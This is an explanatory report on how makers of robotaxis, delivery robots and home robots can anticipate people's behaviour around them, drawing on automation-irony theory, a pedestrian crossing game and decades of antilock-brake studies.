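# Anticipating the safety of autonomous products that operate among people

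## What autonomous products are and what their makers must assume about people

An autonomous product senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions without a person directing each one. Robotaxis are the best-known kind; others include delivery robots and household robots. Most of the people they work among have no training, and many never chose to have the product near them. Before release, the makers have to guess how those people will behave and design the product's behaviour around that guess. The product's safety depends a good deal on whether the guess is right.

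### Four examples

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened the first such service in 2020, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's guide to automated cars, *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*.

A car with partial automation can look much the same from the pavement, but it needs a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and correct it while it steers, accelerates and brakes. Mercedes-Benz chose certain Californian cities for the first American release of one such system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, in December 2026, Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. Partial automation is already common in China, where official figures in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* put it at 70.5% of passenger vehicles.

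A pavement delivery robot is a wheeled box, usually between knee and waist height, that carries a meal or groceries to a customer's door. It travels at about walking pace and has no lane separate from pedestrians.

The simplest home robot is a vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round the furniture. Engineers are now also developing humanoids for the home. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) defines humanoids partly by their ability to use the doors, stairs, furniture and tools that people made to suit their own bodies.

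### What separates them from an appliance

An autonomous product chooses its own actions to reach a goal. A delivery robot, for example, is given only a destination and works out from moment to moment whether to pass left of a lamp post or wait for a dog. *Study on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Product Safety* (2021), which the consultancy CSES wrote for the British product safety office, draws a comparison with a washing machine, which also runs by itself but is not considered autonomous because it follows a programme the owner picks.

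Much of that behaviour may be learned. In machine learning, engineers give software many examples and let a training procedure adjust it until its outputs fit them. Nobody writes a rule that a person glancing over one shoulder may be about to step out, so reviewers have no such rule to check. The product can also change after sale, through software updates or further learning in use. A robot that an inspector approved in March may behave differently on the same street in June, even though it looks the same.

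Liu and colleagues argue that a humanoid's appearance and movements lead people to credit it with intent, understanding and social competence, which can result in confusion or misuse when the robot falls short. This is a premise of their design framework. Their experiment concerns the control of a robot's movements and does not measure what householders believe.

In 2021, CSES found little evidence of real harm from consumer products containing AI, but that finding offers limited reassurance. The study left out vehicles, many of the products it covered used little AI at the time, and CSES suspected that investigators had trouble telling what part the AI had played when something went wrong.

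### Designed behaviour, operating domain and levels

Designed behaviour is what the makers specified or trained the product to do in the conditions they assumed. Those conditions, called the operating domain, are the places, weather, speeds and situations in which the makers intend the product to work. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering body's standard vocabulary for automated driving, gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

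A maker can enforce limits like those with a map, a clock and a cap on speed. Other limits change during the journey. SAE International gives the example of a motorway system that needs visible lane lines and reaches a stretch where they have faded. The system continues briefly by using a digital map or following the car ahead, then alerts a person to take over if the lines stay hidden. People's behaviour is even harder to include in the definition of the domain, because a company that can keep its robotaxis off icy roads still can't keep them off roads where somebody is running for a bus.

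For road vehicles, SAE International sorts automation into six levels, according to how the design divides the driving between person and system.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something goes wrong | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
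| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person, on request or after an evident fault | Limited domain |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited domain |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Any road conditions a human driver could manage |

Partially automated cars are Level 2 and robotaxis are Level 4. According to Kommersant, no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026.

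The levels reflect assumptions about people as well as grades of ability. Each level describes the role that the design gives a person, whatever that person actually does. Under SAE International's definitions, a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. An observer can't work out the level by watching the car, because it depends on what the makers intended and what they told the user. "Level 2" means that the makers are counting on somebody to watch the road, whether or not anybody does.

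### The people around the product

The user is the person who rides in the product or gives it its tasks. A designer has to assume that the user has roughly the right idea of what the product can do. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, their practical guidance for engineers, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf cite truck drivers who used Level 2 features as though they were Level 3 and let their attention lapse. They also describe a less studied case, in which a driver used to a well-equipped car rents a plainer one and, out of habit, leaves it a job that it cannot do. Engineers call this foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the makers did not intend but could have expected from ordinary human behaviour.

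A supervisor is a person whom the makers expect to watch the product and step in when it errs. Examples are the safety driver in a test car and the owner of a partially automated car, who is also its user. The designer assumes that this person will keep watching through hours in which nothing happens, notice an error when it comes and act in time. Designers assume less at Level 3, where the person need only be what SAE International calls "receptive", able to notice an alert much as people notice a fire alarm they weren't listening for.

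Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that supervisors can do what designers ask of them. Safety drivers have to act less often as the car improves, and people are bad at continuous monitoring. A worse problem is that engineers correct the errors safety drivers catch, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones drivers are worst at catching. Bloomfield and colleagues don't quantify this effect, but it requires only that some errors are easier to spot than others.

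A bystander is a person near the product who neither bought it nor controls it, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a visitor to a house with a robot in it. Makers cannot train bystanders or make them read a manual, so they have to assume that bystanders will act within some predictable range and understand the product well enough to act sensibly around it. A proposed definition for the UN's vehicle rules, which the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs summarises, covers both people who use the road knowing its rules and beings who "cannot be expected to respond predictably", such as children and animals. The distinction is useful, although adults who know the rules can also act unpredictably. The maker's safety argument would have to deal with both groups.

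A remote assistant is a distant person who gives the product information or advice when it requests help, without driving it. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle has to detect that it needs help, and the assistant has to see enough through the cameras to answer correctly. Investigators have found cases in which assistants answered incorrectly. The industry has begun to treat the job as one that needs preparation. In August, AVSC (2026), a consortium for automated-vehicle safety, published guidance on training and assessing remote assistants and on designing the screens they use.

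The job title "remote assistant" can mislead because different rules attach different duties to it. The glossary *Automated Driving Roles* notes that in the truck pilot program in Ontario, Canada, a remote assistant oversees the vehicle and may sit inside it, whereas SAE International's remote assistant is outside the vehicle and responds to particular events. An engineer who assumes continuous oversight and a fleet manager who staffs for occasional questions could both use the term without noticing that they mean different things.

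Police officers and road workers also give the product instructions, often without warning. *Automated Driving Roles* explains that under the 1968 UN road traffic convention, an authorised official's directions override signs, signals and road markings. A human driver can respond to a raised palm or a shouted "back up", but a designer has to decide which signals the product will recognise and then assume that a busy officer will use one of them. In April 2026 Britain proposed UN guidance on such instructions (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The proposal's examples include pulling over, giving way and avoiding a particular road, and officials might convey them by lights, sirens, recorded messages or written signs. The proposal would also let makers handle officials' instructions in other ways, such as by letting the officer drive the vehicle.

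### Three sources of danger

Any of these assumptions can fail while the machine itself is in perfect order, so it helps to separate the sources of danger.

One is component failure, such as when a camera stops working, a tyre bursts or a computer crashes. Engineers have long experience with such failures. They can test parts until they break, estimate how often they fail and fit a backup.

Another is design mismatch, where every part works and the product does what its makers designed it to do, but the design does not fit the situation. SAE International makes a related distinction for driver-assistance features. It counts a broken camera as a system failure, but not a brief lapse that comes from the feature's inherent limits. The distinction matters to anyone searching for the cause of a failure, because checking the parts will not reveal a design mismatch. Bloomfield and colleagues cite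 an analysis of accidents with automated vehicles which suggests that failures commonly attributed to human error may stem from wrong design assumptions.

The remaining source is behavioural adaptation, a change in how people act that the product causes but its designers did not intend. Supervisors come to trust the car too much. Other drivers may learn to exploit it. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a poll in which human drivers appeared ready to "bully" automated cars, which they saw as cautious and law-abiding. The poll is weak evidence of how people will drive, because it records what they expect to do, but the motive is plausible. The same guidance describes a subtler possibility on a closed site where nearly all the trucks drive themselves. Staff may get so used to the automated trucks that one with a human driver surprises them.

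Design mismatch and behavioural adaptation overlap. A car may suit someone who supervises it attentively in the first week, but no longer suit the same person twenty weeks later, when their attention has slipped. The two still require different kinds of foresight. Makers need to know the world as it is, including the parts they forgot, to find a design mismatch, whereas finding behavioural adaptation requires knowing how the world will change once their product is in it. The rest of this report covers these two sources of danger, not component failure.

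### A meeting on a narrow pavement

Suppose a pavement is 140 centimetres wide, with a garden wall on one side and parked vans on the other. A delivery robot 60 centimetres wide comes from one end, and a wheelchair user in a chair 70 centimetres wide comes from the other. If they tried to pass, they would have 10 centimetres to spare in total. The makers designed the robot to keep at least 30 centimetres from any person and to stop when it cannot, so it stops.

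This works well with someone on foot, who turns sideways and slips past so the robot can move on. A wheelchair user can't do that, so they wait for the robot to back up, as one person usually does when two meet in a tight spot. The robot stays where it is, because its makers reasoned that a stationary robot cannot run into anybody. After a minute the wheelchair user reverses to the last driveway, rolls down into the road and goes round the vans on the traffic side, sitting low enough to be hard for an approaching driver to see.

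It is sensible for a robot to stop when in doubt, and for a person to go around an obstacle that will not move, but together these two rules have put a person in front of traffic. This happened because the robot's makers assumed that a bystander could step aside. The robot's log contains a detected pedestrian, a correct stop and no contact, so an engineer who read only the log would probably count the encounter as a success.

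A few months later, the wheelchair user has learned to move onto the road as soon as a robot appears at the far end of the street. Some schoolchildren have found that the robot stops for anyone who stands in front of it. They make it stop in the narrow part for fun, so it blocks the pavement more often and for longer. This behavioural adaptation had not begun on the day the robot arrived, so no test that day could have recorded it.

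### What anyone could have known beforehand

Regulators now have to make such judgements in advance. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). China's new mandatory standard, which takes effect in July 2027, requires an automated car to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, according to Global Times. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the UN rules but warned against treating them as the "definitive validation" of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

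The makers of the hypothetical robot could have anticipated its dangers in several ways. Before testing, they could have reasoned from theory about how people treat new machines, or carried out a hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a product could cause harm. They could then have tested a prototype with wheelchair users, simulated thousands of encounters, or run a small trial and counted what went wrong. Once the robot was in use, observers could have watched it on the street, and investigators could have analysed the first serious failure. These methods differ in cost, and the later ones expose the public to the danger while the makers are still learning about it. How much design mismatch and behavioural adaptation can each method reveal, and how much of it before wide release?

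## Theory: why behaviour around a new product is hard to predict

Theory is the easiest of these methods to apply, because it needs no prototype and puts nobody at risk. Most of the relevant theory predates autonomous products. Psychologists developed it by studying control rooms and cockpits, and a planning researcher later added a game-theory model of crossing the road. Makers can use this theory to predict fairly well where people will depart from the plan, but they can predict only poorly how far or how soon.

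### The tasks that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants, where operators keep a process running from a control room.

The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people do them well. These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

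Bainbridge, citing laboratory work on vigilance, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster than the operator and take more into account.

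Taking over is worse, because physical skill fades without use. After months of watching, an experienced operator becomes something like a beginner again, who overshoots and corrects instead of moving the process to a new setting in a few smooth actions. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. This takes time, so operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who responds to an alarm has had no such preparation, and something is probably wrong with the process, so the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training.

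*Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) compares these predictions with real accidents. Bainbridge had written that an operator who takes over might set the process oscillating. This happened on a cruise ship after the captain and a senior officer gave the automated navigation system the wrong sea conditions, then raised its limit on turning to silence the alarms. The second mate took over the watch without knowing about these settings and saw the ship turning harder and harder. He switched the system off and steered by hand, but his corrections made the swings larger until the ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Bainbridge had also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for its effects. When a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine, the autopilot compensated more and more strongly until it reached its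 limit and disengaged. The plane went into a spiralling dive, and the pilots recovered shortly before it would have hit the sea.

The matches are striking, but Strauch picked accidents that illustrate the argument. A list of accidents leaves out every flight on which a bored crew took over and coped, so a designer can't get a failure rate from it. Bainbridge called it impossible to watch effectively for more than half an hour, whereas Strauch writes that the quality of watching deteriorates. Strauch's version seems more accurate, since a supervisor whose attention has slipped will still catch some errors.

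### Passengers and remote assistants

Bainbridge's whole argument applies to the safety driver in a test car and to the owner of a partially automated one.

A robotaxi passenger has nothing to watch and no controls to take over, so lapses of attention and loss of skill stop mattering, but someone must still do the tasks that were not automated. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on the way home from a birthday party in Los Angeles and woke to firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right. Sleeping in a car that drives itself is reasonable, but a human taxi driver would have woken him. Waking passengers was never part of driving, so a company can automate all of the driving and still leave that task to somebody else, in this case the fire brigade.

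Tangermann explains in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* that other leftover tasks go to remote assistants, who may suggest a lane or a path. According to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told a US senator that these workers "are not passively monitoring" its cars. Instead, the car requests advice, receives it within seconds on average, and can reject it.

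If that is how the work goes, the half-hour limit largely drops out, because the assistants answer requests instead of staring at a quiet screen. Bainbridge's point about alarms takes its place. A car whose software misreads a scene without registering any doubt sends no request, and nobody is watching to notice. Assistants also have only seconds to build up a picture of the street, where plant operators allowed themselves a quarter of an hour or more. (The comparison is a little unfair, since choosing a lane is a much smaller job than running a plant.)

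Skill decay remains a problem in one part of the system. Waymo said that some of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 3 kilometres an hour to get out of a traffic lane, but that they had never done so outside training. They would first use the skill for real when a car was already stuck in traffic, which is almost exactly the situation Bainbridge worried about.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) defines remote driving as a task that requires continuous monitoring. A company whose staff switched from advising its cars to driving them remotely would therefore be fully subject again to the limit on attention, which its earlier design had avoided.

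Remote assistants also face a problem that operators in Bainbridge's control rooms did not, because many cars can need their help at once. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or roughly 43 cars each, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). This works if the cars need help at different times, but during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 they needed it together. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day, but that their requests for confirmation piled up and the delays added to the congestion. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have to free one car before another could move.

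Outsiders cannot tell how heavy the remote staff's workload normally is. In a letter to the American road safety regulator, Senator Markey (2026) complained that the companies he had questioned would not disclose how often these staff step in.

Bainbridge suggested that systems should shut themselves down automatically if this causes little disruption. An aircraft in flight is her example of a system that can't do this. A robotaxi or a delivery robot can just stop, but the disruption to other people has to be counted too. When the robot stopped on the narrow pavement, the wheelchair user had to go out into traffic to get past it.

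### Forecasting a setting that does not exist yet

Bainbridge could study plants that were already running, but a designer who wants to know how people will behave around a new product has to study them before it arrives, and its arrival then changes what they do. David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who research how people work with complex technology, described this as the envisioned world problem in 2000.

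*Addressing the envisioned world problem* (Miller and Feigh, 2019) sets out four weaknesses in forecasts of future use. Suppose a city council forecasts what delivery robots will do to its pavements. First, many futures are possible. The robots might replace vans, or they might mostly carry single cups of coffee that people used to fetch themselves. Second, whichever future the council picks, its forecast will lack detail. It may give the number of robots per street but leave out what happens on the morning when everyone's bins are on the pavement. Third, the forecast may have no grounding in evidence, or contradict it, as it would if it relied on one employee watching twenty screens all day for a rare error. The fourth weakness is overconfidence, since people who favour a technology tend to expect only the effects they predicted.

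Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, traces many bad forecasts to the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anything else. In the cases he reviews, the new machine also changed other people's jobs. Those people still had to get their work done, so they worked around the machine's awkward features, which hid the problems from the designers. When a workaround eventually failed, reviewers blamed human error.

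*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes a new monitoring system for heart surgery that did not readily show anaesthetic teams the rapid changes in blood pressure they needed to see. Before each operation, the staff therefore spent a long time plugging in cables, labelling channels and rearranging the display. They came to call the result the "normal" screen. An observer during surgery would have seen a system that worked. The wheelchair user's detour is a similar workaround, and it also keeps the problem out of the delivery robot's record.

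Woods also proposes a "law of stretched systems", under which people use any improvement to do more, faster, until the system is at full capacity again. He quotes a review of military equipment from the Gulf War. The equipment was meant to reduce operators' fatigue, but commanders used it to demand more of them. The same could happen with remote assistance. If each robotaxi needs help half as often, a company can give each assistant twice as many cars. The assistants would then be as busy as before, and the next power cut would leave twice as many cars waiting for each of them.

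All this is a persuasive warning, but it's hard to use. It predicts that people will adapt, but not in which direction or by when, which makes the "law" difficult to prove wrong. The evidence also comes largely from workplaces, where managers set targets and trained staff strive to meet them, but pedestrians have no such targets.

Miller and Feigh offer more practical advice, comparing two approaches to designing for a future setting. In the technology-driven approach, engineers build the product, release it, discover users' workarounds and revise, until the product suits people or the money runs out. They cite an American air traffic control project that took 14 years and $5 billion and never went into service. They recommend the work-driven approach, in which designers start with the constraints that will hold in the future setting whatever technology arrives, then build prototypes of the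 setting as well as the product. In their own example, human spaceflight, a radio signal takes at least four minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so mission control will not be able to talk an astronaut through a task as it happens. Designers can rely on that constraint decades ahead.

Pavements have similar constraints. The makers of the delivery robot could have found the 10-centimetre margin by measuring the pavement and a wheelchair, without any theory of behaviour. The method would have been less useful for predicting that schoolchildren would stop the robot for fun, since no physical limit makes them do it. Miller and Feigh call this kind of analysis necessary but not sufficient, and their case study concerns a space agency that selects and trains everyone involved.

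### The pedestrian crossing game

The children have a reason for what they do, and game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can help work out how people with such reasons will act. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) treats a street crossing as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. Pedestrians today usually give way to cars, even when they have the right of way, because they have much more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car has no drunk or distracted driver, and its makers program it to stop for people. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's model yields to a conventional car but crosses in front of a self-driving one.

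A simple inequality captures the trade-off. A person crosses when

t > q × H

where t is the gain from crossing now, q is the chance that the car does not yield, and H is the harm if it doesn't. Measure both t and H in seconds. Suppose that crossing now saves 10 seconds and that the pedestrian would give up 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, to avoid the collision. The two sides balance when q is 10 divided by 100,000, or 0.0001. (Strictly, the pedestrian gains the 10 seconds only if the car yields, which lowers the threshold by about a hundredth of one per cent.)

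Suppose a pedestrian can either wait 10 seconds for a car to pass or step out in front of it, and regards being hit as equivalent to losing 100,000 seconds. If a human driver fails to yield once in 100 times, stepping out carries an expected loss of 1,000 seconds, so the pedestrian waits. If an automated car fails once in 100,000 times, the expected loss is one second, so the pedestrian crosses. Pedestrians will step out in front of any car they know to fail less than once in 10,000 times.

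The threshold depends heavily on H, which nobody can observe directly. Someone who would give up ten million seconds, nearly four months, to avoid the collision would wait unless the car failed less than once in a million times. Most people would surely give up more than a day to avoid a serious injury, so an H of 100,000 seconds is probably too low for a fast road, though it may be about right for a bump from a slow delivery robot.

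Millard-Ball's argument assumes that the car has room to stop. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour cannot stop within five metres, whatever its software, because its tyres do not grip well enough. A pedestrian who has learned from dozens of encounters that these cars always stop may not have learned that they need room to do it, and could step out when the car is too close.

### Risk compensation

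The crossing game is a special case of risk compensation, an older theory in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, so they receive part of the benefit as time or convenience instead of fewer injuries. In the strong version, people aim for a fixed level of risk and cancel out the whole safety improvement.

With the numbers above, injuries can even rise when automated cars replace human-driven ones, although the automated cars yield a thousand times more reliably. If 100,000 pedestrians at the kerb face cars with human drivers, everyone waits and the cars hit nobody. If the cars are automated, everyone crosses, and on average one car fails to yield and hits somebody. A safety regulator who counted only injuries would consider this a worse outcome. The pedestrians would consider themselves better off, because they save a million seconds between them and value the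 harm at 100,000 seconds.

Some real pedestrians don't wait for human drivers, and human drivers hit many people who took no risk, so automated cars could easily reduce injuries overall. The example shows only that a safer machine does not guarantee a safer street. Researchers have to measure how much of an improvement people offset by taking more risks, as they found with antilock brakes.

### Why pedestrians might still wait

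Perhaps people stay on the kerb out of habit or manners. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where residents walk calmly through traffic that terrifies tourists, because they know the local customs. Millard-Ball's model includes these customs only as an influence on whether drivers yield, so they stop mattering once every car yields. But customs also affect pedestrians directly, and some will wait at a red light on an empty road. This reluctance adds to the right-hand side of the inequality. If breaking the custom feels worse than losing 10 seconds, people won't cross even in front of a car that never fails. Fines and fences, which Millard-Ball expects some cities to try, would add to the same side. Customs can weaken, however, and children tend to feel them less.

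Fear has a similar effect. Pedestrians act on what they believe q to be, and someone facing a large oncoming car may not base that belief on the car's safety statistics.

Pedestrians may also be unable to tell which cars drive themselves, an objection that Millard-Ball's own paper raises, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*. In the example of the two cars, a pedestrian must be more than 99% sure that the approaching car is the automated one for the average risk to fall below one in 10,000. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) includes this uncertainty in a model of a street with no marked crossing, where the pedestrian weighs the car's arrival time against a crossing time of about 2.7 seconds. The objection holds for ordinary-looking cars in mixed traffic. It is much weaker for robotaxis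 with conspicuous sensors on the roof, and it does not apply to delivery robots, which are easy to recognise.

A further objection is that if people exploit cars that always yield, a company can update its whole fleet overnight to yield less often. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a car that doesn't always yield. It follows a model called Sequential Chicken, in which the car and the pedestrian approach each other in small steps, each choosing at every step to go fast or slow. The closer they get, the more likely each is to give way, but the chance that the car keeps going never falls quite to zero, and this remaining chance deters the pedestrian.

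Soni and Fox had 27 people make 20 crossings each in front of a real vehicle. For safety, they limited it to 0.2 metres a second and had a researcher on board hold down a switch that cut the power when released. They slowed the walkers in proportion by making them place a foot on every tile. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested situations. Their tendency to give way as the vehicle approached fitted the model closely, but only if avoiding a conflict was worth about 3 seconds to them. Soni and Fox would expect people to value avoiding a real collision at something like millions of seconds. Under the simple inequality, a person who valued it at 3 seconds would save 4 seconds by walking in front of a car that was certain not to stop, so the figure can't describe behaviour on an ordinary street.

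One likely reason for the low figure is that participants trusted the researcher to stop the vehicle. The researcher made three emergency stops, all after participants deliberately tested this safeguard. Those participants said they would have been less aggressive without it. This evidence is limited, but it supports the reasoning behind the crossing game fairly well, because a few people took more risks once they believed the vehicle would be stopped.

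Soni and Fox also suggest that an uncomfortably close approach might be enough to deter people, without the threat of a collision. By the inequality, if a pedestrian finds the discomfort as bad as losing 30 seconds and stands to save 10, the car has to crowd at least one person in three. A company might find that hard to defend to a regulator, especially when the person is frail, or a child who does not understand the threat. Reprogramming can probably reduce exploitation, but it also frightens some people who weren't exploiting anything.

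### Predictions that observers could check

If Bainbridge is right, supervisors should respond more slowly and less accurately the longer they have gone without needing to act, and a more reliable car should make this worse. Remote assistants should do well on common requests and poorly on rare ones, and their delays should cluster during events that affect many cars at once. Companies could check most of these predictions against logs they already keep.

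The law of stretched systems implies that companies will assign more cars to each assistant as requests become rarer. If companies instead gave assistants more time for each request, that would be evidence against Woods. The claim about overconfidence is just as easy to test if makers write down before release how they expect people to use and respond to the product. Observers could then count the kinds of behaviour that the makers didn't list.

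Millard-Ball's model implies that people will step out more often in front of cars they recognise as automated than in front of similar cars with drivers. The difference should be small at first and grow as people gain experience, and it should appear among residents before visitors. Under risk compensation, the number of crossings should also rise even as each one becomes less risky, so observers need to count the people who cross as well as those who get hurt. If residents still wait at the kerb after several years among cars that always yield, custom and fear affect their behaviour more than the inequality allows.

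## Antilock brakes: one safety forecast checked by several kinds of study

Antilock brakes are much simpler than a robotaxi, but they raised the same question about how people would respond, which researchers studied for more than twenty years. When a driver brakes hard enough to lock the wheels, the car skids and may not respond to steering. Antilock brakes sense when a wheel is about to lock, then release and reapply its brake many times a second, so the driver can keep steering and, on many surfaces, stop sooner.

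### The forecast

In early track trials, test drivers braked from a set speed, and cars with antilock brakes stopped in less distance on wet surfaces and stayed under control. A German engineer expected 10 to 15% fewer accidents with injuries or heavy damage if every car in Germany had the brakes. Alison Smiley's 2001 article *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces this optimistic forecast to tests like these, but Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, writes that it came from records of crashes among cars without the brakes. Neither method could detect a change in how people drive with antilock brakes.

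Later American tests confirmed that the brakes worked. Kahane and Dang (2009) report in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* that the car did not swing sideways in any of 494 straight-line stops. Antilock brakes typically shortened stopping distances by 14% on wet asphalt and concrete but lengthened them by 28% on gravel. The drivers were experts who knew to press the pedal firmly and keep it down.

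Evans quotes a 1938 article in the *American Journal of Psychology* that had already argued that better brakes would not make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn their new stopping distance and leave themselves less room.

### Signs that drivers used up the benefit

In 1991 Smiley and a colleague tested this idea by letting 80 drivers, 40 of them with antilock brakes, choose their own speed on a track. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) report in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* that the experimenters told all 40 what the brakes could do and gave half of them 30 minutes' practice at emergency stops. On the wet track, the drivers who had practised went slightly faster, so they needed as much room for an emergency stop as drivers with ordinary brakes.

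Few motorists get a briefing like that. Mazzae and colleagues cite a telephone survey by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, in which 65% of drivers with antilock brakes had received no instruction about them before using the car. Of all respondents, 18% did not know whether their car had antilock brakes.

Researchers in Norway unobtrusively measured 213 taxis heading for an airport and found that those with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely. Traffic was too dense to show any difference in speed. The researchers did not assign the cars to drivers, so the drivers who followed more closely may have differed in other ways too.

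A study in Munich dealt with that objection by assigning taxis with and without the brakes at random. The two groups crashed about equally often, but in different ways. Evans adds that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they seemed to prevent, so the brakes probably reduced total harm even though the number of crashes stayed about the same.

The Highway Loss Data Institute, a US insurance research body, compared 1991 cars without antilock brakes with the 1992 versions of the same models, which had them. Owners made about 8 claims per 100 vehicles for both model years. The average claim was $2,215 for the 1991 cars and $2,293 for the 1992 cars, but the difference wasn't significant. Winter claims in northern states didn't differ significantly either.

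Smiley concluded in Issues in Science and Technology that drivers had traded the whole safety benefit for mobility. The insurance figures are weak support for this. Kahane and Dang point out that many claims come from low-speed bumps, which antilock brakes would hardly affect. Evans, who worked for General Motors and studied seven of its models, found that the brakes cut the risk of crashing on wet roads by about 10%, assuming they made no difference on dry ones. If a fifth of crashes happen on wet roads, the brakes would prevent only about 2% of all crashes, too few for the Munich or insurance studies to detect.

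### Ordinary roads and thirteen years of crashes

NHTSA looked for the change in behaviour on public roads. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) measured the speed of passing cars at four sites in Ohio and used number plates to identify those with antilock brakes. They found no significant difference in speed on wet or dry roads. The cars with antilock brakes were slightly faster on average at every site, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen if the brakes made no difference. Car age might also explain it, since people drove newer cars faster and those cars were more likely to have the brakes. The researchers concluded that drivers were not adapting in real traffic, but the difference was too small and uncertain to show whether they were.

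In the follow-up study, Mazzae and colleagues lent instrumented cars to twelve commuters, who each drove for a month with antilock brakes and a month without. The drivers knew which brakes they had, but thought the purpose was to test recording equipment. When driving at 55 miles an hour or faster, they averaged 65.1 with antilock brakes and 65.3 without. They also didn't brake harder or change lanes more abruptly with antilock brakes. Sensors recorded following distances for only half the drivers, who if anything left a longer gap with antilock brakes.

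The researchers argued that their method was sensitive enough because it readily showed that younger drivers went about 3 miles an hour faster than older ones. But Evans suspected a much smaller effect, perhaps like the 1% rise in speed that another researcher had observed when drivers wore seat belts. At 65 miles an hour, a 1% rise is about two-thirds of a mile an hour, and twelve people's commutes vary enough to hide it. The study is good evidence against a large change in ordinary commuting, but it can't rule out a small one.

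A small change in speed matters less if crashes still fall. Kahane and Dang compared American crashes from 1995 to 2007 involving vehicle models with and without antilock brakes. For each group, they compared the number of crashes that the brakes might affect with the number that the brakes could hardly affect, such as those in which the vehicle was stationary and another hit it.

| Change with antilock brakes | Cars | Pickups, SUVs and vans |
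|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 6% fewer | 8% fewer |
| All fatal crashes | 1% fewer (not significant) | 1% more (not significant) |
| Fatal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or animals | 13% fewer | 14% fewer |
| Fatal crashes in which the vehicle ran off the road | 9% more | 6% more (not significant) |

Crashes with non-fatal injuries fell by about as much as crashes in general. So if American roads are a fair comparison, the German forecast for injuries was about twice as high as it should have been. The brakes saved few lives on balance. Smiley's conclusion was also wrong, at least for the United States, because a good part of the benefit remained.

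The increase in cars running off the road is harder to explain. For fatal crashes it was 28% in the early 1990s, and it shrank after NHTSA and the industry began teaching drivers not to pump the pedal or let go when it vibrated. According to Issues in Science and Technology, a police officer in a high-speed chase made this mistake in one of the first accidents involving the brakes. Not knowing how to use the brakes may therefore have caused more of the increase than bolder driving did. Another possibility is a design mismatch, in which a panicking driver turns the wheel sharply while braking and steers off the road because antilock brakes keep the wheels from locking. With locked wheels, the car would have continued straight. Kahane and Dang found little evidence that the brakes made drivers more aggressive, but acknowledged that they had no convincing explanation for the 9% increase that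 remained.

Antilock brakes could also shift risk from one driver to another. Evans estimated that on wet roads, cars with antilock brakes hit the car ahead 32% less often but were hit from behind 30% more often. This could occur even if no one changed how they drove, because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react.

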